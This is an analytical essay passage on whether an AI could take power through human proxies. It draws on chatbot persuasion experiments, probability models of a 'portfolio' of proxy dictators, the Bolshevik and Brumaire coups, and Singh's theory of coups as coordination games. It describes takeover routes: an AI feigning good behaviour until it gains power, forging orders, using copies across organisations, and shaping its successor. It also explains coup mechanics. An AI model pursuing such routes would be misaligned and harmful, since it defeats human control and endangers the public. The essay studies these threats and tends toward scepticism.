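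The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits reduced the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the human and AI groups, this number correlated closely with persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

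The AI made more assertions than a person can type. It does not seem to have sensed people's hopes and fears, the skill Alexander had in mind, any better than a champion debater could. Its advantage in volume should be large in any written exchange with someone willing to read, and it may be smaller in speech or face to face, which the researchers did not test.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

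An earlier, larger set of experiments pointed to the same cause. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, with a shift of 10.6 points against 8.3. Instructions based on other theories of persuasion worked less well, and some, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction.

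Training a model to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the average opinion shift produced by a small open model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. By comparison, the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing in a model's initial training would add only 1.6 points.

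Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average and never more than one. That counts against James Miller's suggestion that an AI would outdo the Bolsheviks at propaganda because it could write a different message for each reader. These models had only a questionnaire's worth of information, and an AI that had known someone for years might tailor its messages better. But tailoring, a widespread worry about AI propaganda, has so far mattered less than the quantity of argument.

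The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims the model made under those conditions were inaccurate.

These findings support the efficient-market objection in one respect. If anyone with a laptop can have a persuasive AI, then a usurper's opponents can have one too, and a method that everybody uses stops being an advantage. The later experiments did not test this, since no persuader faced a rival. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even with equal access, the companies that build the best systems would keep a great deal of influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

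### From a changed opinion to a loyal follower

A usurper's followers have to stay loyal for years, accept personal risk and resist organised opponents who try to win them over. The experiments did not measure any of these directly, but some of the results are relevant.

Opinions that an AI has changed tend to drift back. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger than the humans', but a shift of two points on a hundred-point scale is very far from allegiance.

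Repetition might change this. Total attendance at Hitler's rallies was a few million over six years, whereas hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The experiments do not show whether the effects of many conversations add up or whether people get used to the arguments and stop responding.

The best evidence on personal risk comes from the fourth experiment of 2026, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale, because the donors gave something up. But a pound was the most anyone could lose, while a Nazi stormtrooper in 1932 risked injury or death in street fights, and a conspirator against a modern state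 risks prison. We don't know how quickly the AI's advantage shrinks as people have to risk more to go along with it. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

The experiments had no organised opposition. The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody argued the other side or warned them about the persuader. Hitler's one measurable success as a campaigner came under similar conditions, against an opponent who did not go out to campaign. In the parliamentary elections, when rival parties were also campaigning, his visits made almost no difference. One conversation with an AI would probably also achieve less in a real political contest than it did in these experiments. However, researchers have not found that people discount messages labelled as AI-written, so AI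 persuaders may not provoke much resistance just by being AI.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* draws another kind of evidence for loyalty from "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot. Some people with these delusions act on behalf of an AI character and ruin their own lives. The essay concludes that existing AI can already manipulate some humans into serving it, and that smarter systems will be able to manipulate less vulnerable people. These cases suggest a deeper attachment than the survey experiments produced. But delusional people make poor conspirators, and the essay gives no figures for how many there are.

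Readers of the essay disagreed about how far the point extends. One noticed that people who say they are in love with a chatbot are seldom young engineers or security experts, whose skills a plot would need. The same reader thought an AI could succeed without being a mastermind, by serving as a focal point for dissatisfied people who would not otherwise have worked together. Five fairly able people with different skills and complete trust in a shared go-between might get a lot done.

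Another reader argued that AI should overtake humans at persuasion much later than at mathematics, because evolution has long rewarded humans for persuading each other but not for doing mathematics. The 2026 results suggest that AI has already overtaken humans at written argument. They don't measure the hold that a cult leader such as Charles Manson had over his followers, which one reader attributed more to drugs and power games than to arguments.

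### The arithmetic of a portfolio

The essay concedes that most people with a dictator's ambitions fail, and the portfolio is its answer. If each proxy has a 0.1% chance of taking over a country, and 1,000 proxies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The essay gives no figure of its own, but it argues that dictators did not rise by pure luck, because most of them had an unusually explicit desire for power, a trait far rarer among everyone else. This argument is sound, but it is compatible with very poor odds. If one in 10,000 adults in a country of 50 million adults has such a desire, that is 5,000 people. If one of them becomes dictator, each had a one in 5,000 chance, which is 10,000 times the average adult's chance but still small. A portfolio of 1,000 proxies with those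 odds would fail about four times in five.

The AI could improve the odds by helping its proxies, especially if it concentrated on those who were doing well. Suppose a proxy has to gather a following, build a party, win office and then remove the checks on that office, with an 18% chance of getting through each stage. The overall chance is about 0.1%. If the AI helps the few who have built a party, doubling their chances at each of the two remaining stages, each proxy's overall chance rises to about 0.4%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds rises to about 98%.

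All of this assumes that the proxies fail independently. The portfolio looks much weaker if they can fail for the same reason, or if early failures alert defenders.

| How the 1,000 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 0.1% chance each | 63% |
| A 50% chance that a shared problem dooms them all; otherwise 0.2% each | 43% |
| A 90% chance that a shared problem dooms them all; otherwise 1% each | 10% |
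| One after another, 0.1% each, with a 1% chance each time of exposing the whole scheme | 9% |
| One after another, starting at 0.1%, with each failure making the next attempt 1% less likely to succeed | 10% |

A shared problem limits the whole portfolio, however large it is:

chance of at least one success = chance that no shared problem exists × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *p* is each proxy's chance of success if no shared problem dooms them all, and *n* is the number of proxies. The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so if there is a 90% chance of a shared problem, even a million proxies have at most a 10% chance that any of them succeeds. General prosperity could be such a problem. In Germany in 1928, a thousand agitators would all have faced voters who had jobs. The AI itself could be another, since all its proxies would rely on the same adviser, with the same blind spots and perhaps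 the same bank accounts.

Exposure works in much the same way. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of giving the scheme away, exposure is ten times as likely as success to come first, and adding more proxies hardly helps. This is a numerical version of the efficient-market objection, in which defenders learn from what they see. The objection is weaker if they see little. Most failed politicians simply lose an election, and nobody investigates who was advising them. If the risk of exposure were only 0.1% per attempt, the chance of success would be back up to 43%.

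The proxy also has to keep obeying the AI after he wins. The essay suggests that AI surveillance will help future dictators control their subordinates, but in this plan the dictator is the AI's subordinate, and he has an army and the power to have its servers seized. If only one victorious proxy in ten stayed loyal, the original 63% would fall to about 10%. That figure leaves aside what the AI could do with a loyal dictator while it still needed human workers. The conservatives of 1933 are a warning, since they thought Hitler was working for them. In the purge of June 1934, his regime murdered two of Papen's closest associates and confined Papen to his house. An AI might have a stronger hold on its proxy than the conservatives had on Hitler, because the proxy would depend on it for advice and information and it would know his secrets.

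## The position a usurper already holds

Franz von Papen persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler partly because he was a former chancellor whom the president liked. A stranger with the same arguments would probably never have got a meeting. Most people who seize power start with advantages of this kind, such as an office, old comrades, a legal claim to obedience, or beliefs they share with the people they need. The objection from social embeddedness is that usurpers succeed by using relationships they already have, so their success is weak evidence about what an outsider with only intelligence could do. Even the conquistadors, who were outsiders, brought soldiers and needed local allies.

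### The Bolsheviks in October 1917

Miller, in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, calls the Bolsheviks a "relatively small, disciplined faction". They were small in membership, with estimates for the autumn of 1917 running from about 200,000 to 350,000 in a country of more than 150 million people. But they won just under a quarter of the vote in the Constituent Assembly election, which began less than three weeks after they took power. The Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, won nearly 40%. The Bolshevik vote varied enormously from place to place.

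| Who voted | Approximate Bolshevik share |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 24% |
| City of Petrograd | 45% |
| City of Moscow | 48% |
| Soldiers on the Northern Front | 56% |
| Soldiers on the Western Front | 67% |
| Soldiers on the Romanian Front | 15% |

The Northern and Western Fronts were the closest to Petrograd and Moscow, so the Bolsheviks were strongest among the troops who could reach the two main cities soonest. These figures are an imperfect guide to Bolshevik support in October. The Bolsheviks were already in government when people voted, which may have helped them. But some people who voted for the Socialist Revolutionaries preferred that party's left wing, which had split off and sided with the Bolsheviks after the party drew up its candidate lists.

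The Bolsheviks also had an institution to act through, the Petrograd soviet. Factories and regiments elected this council, which had competed with the government for authority since the spring. In March it had told soldiers to obey the government's military orders only when these did not conflict with its own. The Bolsheviks won a majority there in September, and Leon Trotsky became chairman. The soviet's Military Revolutionary Committee directed the takeover. When the committee sent its own commissars to the regiments in October, most of the garrison accepted them or stayed neutral. Few soldiers fought, but the government could find hardly anyone to defend it.

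The Bolsheviks had achieved little before 1917, though they were already well organised. *The Russian Bolshevik Revolution (Mar-Nov 1917)* (2023), a blog history, describes how the tsar's secret police had driven most of their leaders into exile abroad or in Siberia. Lenin sometimes went months without contact with anyone in Russia, and two of the party's leaders turned out to be police agents. Lenin's gifts and the party's discipline can't by themselves explain why it won in 1917, because it had both in the years when it was losing.

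The Bolsheviks acquired their position quickly. In June 1917 they had only 105 of the 822 voting delegates at the first national congress of soviets, and in July the government ordered Lenin's arrest. Three months later they controlled the capital. A usurper can therefore start from a weak position and strengthen it. The Bolsheviks did so by winning elections in factories and regiments where their members already worked or served. An AI could do this only through people.

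### Bonaparte in November 1799

Miller also lists Napoleon Bonaparte among the unusually capable strategists whose rise suggests what a superintelligence could do. Bonaparte took power on 9 November 1799 in the coup of 18 Brumaire, named after that day's date in the French revolutionary calendar. At the time, France had an executive of five directors and a two-chamber legislature, made up of the Council of Ancients and the Council of Five Hundred.

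The plan began with one of the directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who wanted a new constitution and needed a general to help him impose it. His earlier choice had died in battle that August. Bonaparte was famous for his victories in Italy and had just come home from Egypt, where he had left his army without orders to do so. His brother Lucien was president of the Five Hundred.

On the first day, allies in the Council of Ancients announced they had discovered a Jacobin plot. The chamber voted to move the legislature to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, as the constitution allowed, but exceeded its constitutional powers by also giving Bonaparte command of the troops around the capital. Sieyès and another director resigned, a third agreed to go, and soldiers detained the remaining two.

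The next day Bonaparte nearly ruined the plan. He gave a rambling speech to the Ancients and then walked into the Five Hundred, where deputies shoved him and shouted for the chamber to outlaw him. His grenadiers got him out. Lucien, the president of the Five Hundred, refused to hold a vote on outlawing his brother, left the hall, and told the legislature's own guards that deputies with daggers were terrorising the majority. Because he was president, the guards believed him or acted as if they did. Soldiers cleared the hall, and that night a small group of deputies appointed Bonaparte, Sieyès and the other director who had resigned as consuls.

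The conspirators were a small minority of the French, but they included two of the five directors, the president of one chamber and the general commanding the troops. If a private citizen as able as Bonaparte had made the same speeches, the guards would have thrown him out. Bonaparte's ability shows more clearly in the following weeks, when he pushed Sieyès aside and became First Consul. Ability can therefore help explain which insider takes power, even when only insiders can compete.

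Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It expects that the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup will already hold powerful positions, as heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet made the objection more general in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet was disputing the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people could improve itself until it was far smarter. In his view, intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of tools, and a better brain achieves little without them. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. He argued that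 if brains mattered most, people with extraordinarily high IQs would already have taken over the world.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He agreed that no mind works independently of its surroundings, but denied that this puts a low limit on what a mind can do. He argued that human brains are all much the same size and design, so we can infer little from the gap between Einstein and an average person about a mind that runs a million times faster. By Chollet's reasoning, he added, someone could look at the cleverest chimpanzee and conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

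Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days, without any human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. He argued that an AI may need some experience of the world, but that Chollet had not shown it would need decades of it. Chollet's comparison with feral children has since weakened, because language models train on vast amounts of human writing and so start with much of the culture that such children lack.

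Yudkowsky is right that the cleverest people do not show the limit of what intelligence can achieve. But Chollet's observation that exceptionally intelligent people seldom gain exceptional power weakens the lower-bound premise, because an AI that matched Lenin or Bonaparte only in intelligence would lack whatever else brought them to power.

Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who, led by four chess masters, discussed their moves in an online forum. The match shows that one strong mind can defeat many weaker ones that coordinate badly. But Kasparov didn't need anyone else to carry out his moves, whereas Bonaparte needed soldiers to carry out his orders.

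Yudkowsky also describes a route to power that requires no office. An AI that could design proteins to order might build its own biological machinery and stop depending on most of the human economy. If that is possible, the objection from embeddedness doesn't apply to such an AI. But Lenin and Bonaparte aren't useful precedents for it either, because they gained power entirely through other people, so the case for this route has to rest on biology and engineering.

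### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most detailed sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools.

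They accept that AI systems will probably keep getting more capable. The fear of losing control then depends on a chain with two steps:

greater capability → greater power → loss of control

People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI would share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent that step by limiting what capable systems are allowed to do. Their methods include audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and the computer security rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it could not escape them by improving its own design.

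They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This process would catch a clumsy system, but it might not catch one that behaved well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Bonaparte's career is a reason for caution. In October 1795 he used cannon against a royalist rising in Paris to protect the government that was about to hand over to the Directory. He was promoted for this, and four years later he overthrew the Directory.

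The argument also has a gap that matters for coups, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, which they think needs its own analysis. They also concede that when people must approve every action an AI takes, the approval tends to become a formality, or a less careful competitor wins. Their safeguards therefore depend on organisations accepting some competitive disadvantage to keep control. Such control can fail when the institution behind it weakens, as it did when war weakened the tsarist state, whose police had held the Bolsheviks down for years.

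*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. That is true, but gradual change would give people time to notice which systems were gaining power and restrict them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiment in which an AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers is slight evidence against this prediction. But they had said in advance that giving up a small bonus is a weak test, because people often donate to charity willingly.

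### The places AI systems already occupy

Defenders of the analogy can reply that AI systems are no longer outsiders, because people are giving them positions. Miller's closest precedent is the British East India Company, which came to India to trade. It acquired an army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It ended up ruling much of the subcontinent. Miller thinks AI systems that companies introduce to manage trade or logistics could likewise drift into governing.

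AI companies have gone furthest in handing over work to AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In September it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. A company that sells AI also has unusual skill and interest in using it.

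Other businesses have moved more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Across American firms of all sizes, AI adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). These figures fit the gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe better than a sudden transfer of control. The two had already warned against confusing use with dependence. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

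Governments are also adopting AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its roughly three million military and civilian personnel access to a platform with Google's Gemini model. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, had gone further and named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a human.

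The dispute is partly about how far this will go. According to a forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has himself described a future in which AI makes most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook makes now, though the post's author worries about having misunderstood him. If the account is right, Narayanan's position allows AI systems a great deal of influence inside companies, as long as people can still take it away.

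### Whether access is like an office

People can usually take away an AI's access more easily than they can dismiss a usurper. When Alexander Kerensky, the head of the Russian government, tried to close the Bolsheviks' newspapers on the eve of their takeover, soldiers loyal to the Military Revolutionary Committee reopened the press within hours. Kerensky had the right to act against the Bolsheviks but too few people to enforce his orders. A company can cut off an AI system by canceling its passwords, without needing soldiers to enforce the decision.

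The company still has to be willing. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within five days. Miller takes this as a small preview of an AI that has become too useful to remove. OpenAI's staff were defending a person they knew, and few people would risk their jobs for a piece of software. But dependence can protect a system even when nobody is loyal to it. A company has a financial reason to remove a suspect AI only if

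chance of serious harm × cost of that harm > cost of doing without the system

Suppose managers think there is a 1% chance that a system will cause $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $500,000. If it only drafts emails and would cost $20,000 to replace, they should remove it. If it runs orders and payroll and would cost $5 million to replace, removing it makes financial sense only if they think the chance of harm is above 10%. Competition between AI suppliers reduces the cost of replacement by making it easier to switch to another model. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company, so regulators might want a system removed when its owner does not.

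An AI's access also gives it no right to command, whereas Lucien Bonaparte addressed the guards at Saint-Cloud as president of the chamber they protected. An AI that advises a minister may get its way for years, but only because the minister's staff think they are obeying the minister. If the minister disowns the AI's instructions, the staff have no reason to follow them. The AI's influence is therefore weakest in an open struggle over who is in charge, which is when a coup plotter most needs an official position. The AI might avoid such a struggle by forging orders or by never letting the minister notice a conflict.

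Computers are different because they check credentials, not legitimacy. A server will carry out a command from anyone who holds the right key. An AI system connected directly to machines therefore has something very close to command of them, and least privilege, which means giving the system only the access its work requires, becomes much more important than who has legal title.

Finally, an officer holds one post, whereas copies of a single model can work in thousands of organisations at once. The conspirators of 1799 had to recruit a director, a general and the president of a chamber separately, and any of them might have refused or revealed the plot. Copies of one model might already be working for a ministry, its suppliers and its bank, and they would tend to make similar choices in similar situations. This similarity could replace some of the trust that comrades build over years. But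 each copy may have access to very little, and copies in different organisations may have no way to contact one another.

The copies' similarity is also a weakness, since a developer that catches one copy plotting can withdraw them all. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a model that waited to seize power would usually be replaced before it could act, and its plan would then depend on its successor sharing its aims. Anthropic's figures matter because a model that writes most of the code at the company that trains its successor has some opportunity to influence that successor.

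## Why coups turn on what soldiers expect of each other

The Russian government of October 1917 and the French government of November 1799 both fell without losing a battle, because armed men would not defend them. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a general explanation of such behaviour, based on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

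Singh thinks that most officers caught up in a coup want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting their fellow soldiers. They can't know who will win, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters who understand this try to make their success look certain. Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that "a coup has to appear to be inevitable".

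### Coups as battles and coups as elections

Singh was arguing against two older accounts. The strategist Edward Luttwak, in his handbook *Coup d'État*, treated a coup much like a small battle, which the side with more speed, secrecy and tactical skill will probably win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach's (2017) review of Singh's book, summarises Singh's objection that both sides in a coup belong to the country they hope to rule, so neither wants to ruin it in a civil war. They hold back some of their force, and usually surrender or run when they start losing.

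The other account treats a coup as a violent kind of election, in which each side tries to convince undecided officers that its cause is right. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the attempt by German officers to kill Hitler and seize the state on 20 July 1944 was the country's last election, with only the generals voting. Singh rejects this account too. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose. They said they had backed whoever seemed likely to win, to protect themselves and their men.

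Officers may say this after a coup because it is safer to admit to prudence than to having believed in a disgraced ruler. But there is other evidence that opinions held before a coup are a poor guide to who will support it. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule. Singh cited Mali in reply, and the reviewer conceded that such surveys do not predict how much support a later coup will get.

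The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's main case outside Ghana. It fits the battle account badly because the plotters failed despite having much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance. In Singh's telling, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their soldiers would obey, and at the last moment they called off an attack on the parliament building where Yeltsin was. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

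### A lieutenant at the radio station

Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. One is the coup attempt of 17 April 1967 against the National Liberation Council, the junta that had ruled since the previous year. Lieutenant Samuel Arthur led soldiers from a reconnaissance regiment stationed at Ho, in the east of the country. A fellow plotter, Lieutenant Moses Yeboah, killed Lieutenant General Emmanuel Kotoka, a leading member of the junta, after what EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt* describes as heavy fighting.

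Arthur went to Broadcasting House in Accra, the home of the national radio station, and announced that he had taken over the country. Then he played "Guitar Boy", a Nigerian hit that gave the operation its name. According to GhanaWeb (2024), he next hurried to his girlfriend's house to find out whether she had heard him on the radio, though the story may be embellished. Loyal soldiers quickly put down the uprising, and a firing squad executed Arthur and Yeboah on 9 May.

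Arthur had done much of what a handbook would recommend. He surprised the government, his men killed a senior general, and he used the radio to claim victory. On Singh's theory, he failed because his claim was hard to believe. A lieutenant commands few soldiers, so an officer who heard the broadcast had little reason to think the rest of the army had accepted it. If Arthur did leave the station, he also gave up his best means of persuading other officers.

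Kotoka had made a similar broadcast from the same station fourteen months earlier, and his coup succeeded. Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events* reproduces an account of that day by Kwame Nkrumah, the president Kotoka overthrew. Nkrumah wrote that the plotters sent 124 men to take the station and that his guards held up all but eight of them. Those eight captured it without trouble, and at six in the morning Kotoka arrived and announced that the army and the police had taken over. Nkrumah called the announcement premature because resistance was still growing an hour later.

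Nkrumah was abroad and had reason to make his enemies look weak, so his numbers may be wrong. If he was right about the order of events, Kotoka announced a victory before he had won it, and the announcement came true. Kotoka had advantages that Arthur lacked. He was a senior officer who commanded a brigade, and by six o'clock the police had already rounded up most of the ministers, so anyone in Accra who checked would have found part of his claim to be true.

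*Broadcasting House Accra*, a local history page, claims that every Ghanaian coup and attempted coup between 1966 and 1981 began at the radio station. If so, holding the station can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. The outcome must have depended more on what the plotters could credibly say once they were inside. Orbach reports that Singh advises plotters to spend little time justifying the coup and to insist that the most important commanders have already joined.

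### Focal points and common knowledge

Singh borrows his explanation from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. For example, it doesn't matter whether people drive on the left or the right, as long as they all choose the same side. Either arrangement lasts once people expect it, because nobody gains by being the only driver to switch.

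The economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without having arranged it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but each person could expect the other to think of these. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, meaning one that people converge on because each expects the others to.

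The existing government is normally the focal point for its army. Tom Davidson, discussing Singh's book in the AXRP interview, points out that this can be true even when the soldiers hate the government. Each soldier expects that the others would arrest him if he rebelled, and they would, because they expect the same of their own colleagues. To win, a plotter has to make the soldiers expect each other to obey the new leader, so that obeying becomes the safe choice.

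Private messages are a poor way to convince commanders that others will join a coup. Suppose a plotter telephones ten commanders separately and tells each one that the coup is under way. All ten know about it, but none knows whether the other nine do, so none can be sure that the others are preparing to change sides. A broadcast reaches them all at once, and each knows that the others are listening. This creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the coup is under way, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Singh took much of this part of his argument from Michael Chwe, whose book *Rational Ritual* uses common knowledge to explain public ceremonies.

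A broadcast makes it common knowledge only that somebody has claimed victory. Listeners still have to decide whether to believe the claim and whether their colleagues will, which is why plotters also occupy well-known buildings and why silence from the other side helps them so much. Davidson describes another method, which Singh discusses. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, though some have given only vague answers. If nobody objects, each commander sees the others appear to consent and concludes that he would be alone if he spoke up.

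A minority can win this way. Davidson imagines a plotter with a tenth of the army who seizes the main buildings, frightens the key commanders into silence and claims general support. Most of the army may prefer the old government, and if these soldiers knew that about each other, they could easily crush the coup. But to find out they would have to ask, and a soldier who asks reveals that he is disloyal to plotters who may already be in charge.

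### A commander's decision

A simple model with invented numbers shows how confident an officer has to be that a coup will succeed before he joins it. Suppose the plotters ask a commander for support. If he joins and the coup succeeds, he gains 1, perhaps through promotion. If he joins and it fails, he loses 4, because he faces prison or a firing squad. If he stays out, he gets 0 either way.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
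|---|---|---|
| He joins | 1 | −4 |
| He stays out | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance of success as he sees it. On average, joining gives him

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 0.8. He should therefore join only if he thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance of success. The figure depends entirely on how much he could lose compared with what he could gain.

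Now suppose that every commander faces the same choice and that the coup succeeds if half of them join. If each is sure the others will join, they all join because success looks certain. If each is sure the others will stay out, nobody joins because joining looks suicidal. Whichever they expect, they turn out to be right. All the commanders in this example would be better off if the coup succeeded, yet they may fail to carry it out.

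Plotters can also threaten those who stay out. If they persuade the commander that they will purge anyone who held back, so that he would lose 3 by staying out of a successful coup, the chance of success he needs before joining falls from 80% to 50%. A commander who dislikes the plotters may then join them because he expects them to win, which helps explain how an unpopular coup can succeed.

So far the model allows either outcome but gives no way to predict which will happen. Economists have tried to settle this with global games, in which each person has a slightly different private impression of the situation. Those with the most favourable impressions of the coup's strength join, and the rest stay out. A commander exactly on the borderline between joining and staying out doesn't know how his impression compares with his colleagues'. He may be the most optimistic of them all, in which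 case no one else will join, or the most pessimistic, in which case everyone else will. If he has no reason to think any place in this ranking more likely than another, he will consider every level of support equally likely, from none of the other units to all of them.

For such a commander the chance of success depends only on how much support the coup needs. If it needs half the units, he thinks there is a 50% chance that at least half will join, which is well short of the 80% he requires. If a tenth is enough, he thinks the chance is 90%, so he joins. In general, with *k* as the share of units the coup needs, he joins only if

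1 − *k* > 0.8

which means that *k* has to be less than a fifth. The other commanders reason in the same way, so the model predicts that nearly all of them will join a coup that needs less than a fifth of the units and that hardly any will join one that needs more.

The table repeats both calculations for different losses, with the gain from a successful coup fixed at 1.

| Loss if he joins and the coup fails | Chance of success he needs | Share of units that must be enough, if he thinks every level of support equally likely |
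|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| 4 | Above 80% | Below 20% |
| 9 | Above 90% | Below 10% |

This result is discouraging for plotters, and it explains how they behave. They can reduce the support they need by acting only in the capital and arresting the few commanders who might resist, so that most of the army only has to stay in its barracks. Davidson's plotter with a tenth of the army relies on this. Plotters can also change what the borderline commander believes. Once he has heard a convincing broadcast and knows that his colleagues have too, he thinks full support is more likely than none.

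### How often coups succeed

About half of all recorded coup attempts succeed. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compared their own count with several others, including those of Singh and of Powell and Thyne. The table adds a more recent total from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which defines coups more broadly.

| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
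|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

By the end of 2023 Powell and Thyne's list had grown to 491 attempts, of which 245 were successful, still almost exactly half. On 29 August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned that larger updates in the following weeks would substantially revise the list.

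The datasets agree overall but differ on many individual cases. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's list, dropped 34 of its coups and added 37 others. Some of the dropped cases were mutinies, in which soldiers rose against their officers without trying to take over the government. Albrecht and colleagues also counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days, instead of seven.

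About half of coup attempts succeed, but this overstates the odds for anyone considering a coup, because plotters mostly act when their prospects look good, and those who give up or get caught early are not counted. The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Counting these as failures lowers its success rate from 54% to 41%, and many other plots must have gone undiscovered. The commander in the model would stay out of even an actual attempt if he knew nothing else about it, because he would put its chance of success at about 50%, which is too low for him to join.

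Singh found that higher-ranking plotters are more likely to succeed. He distinguishes coups from the top, usually led by generals; coups from the middle, led by majors and colonels, who command the fighting units; and coups from the bottom, led by enlisted men and junior officers up to captain. Senior generals can summon other commanders, control what they hear and make it seem that everything has been arranged. Colonels and sergeants have to create that impression by force, so their attempts more often end in bloodshed.

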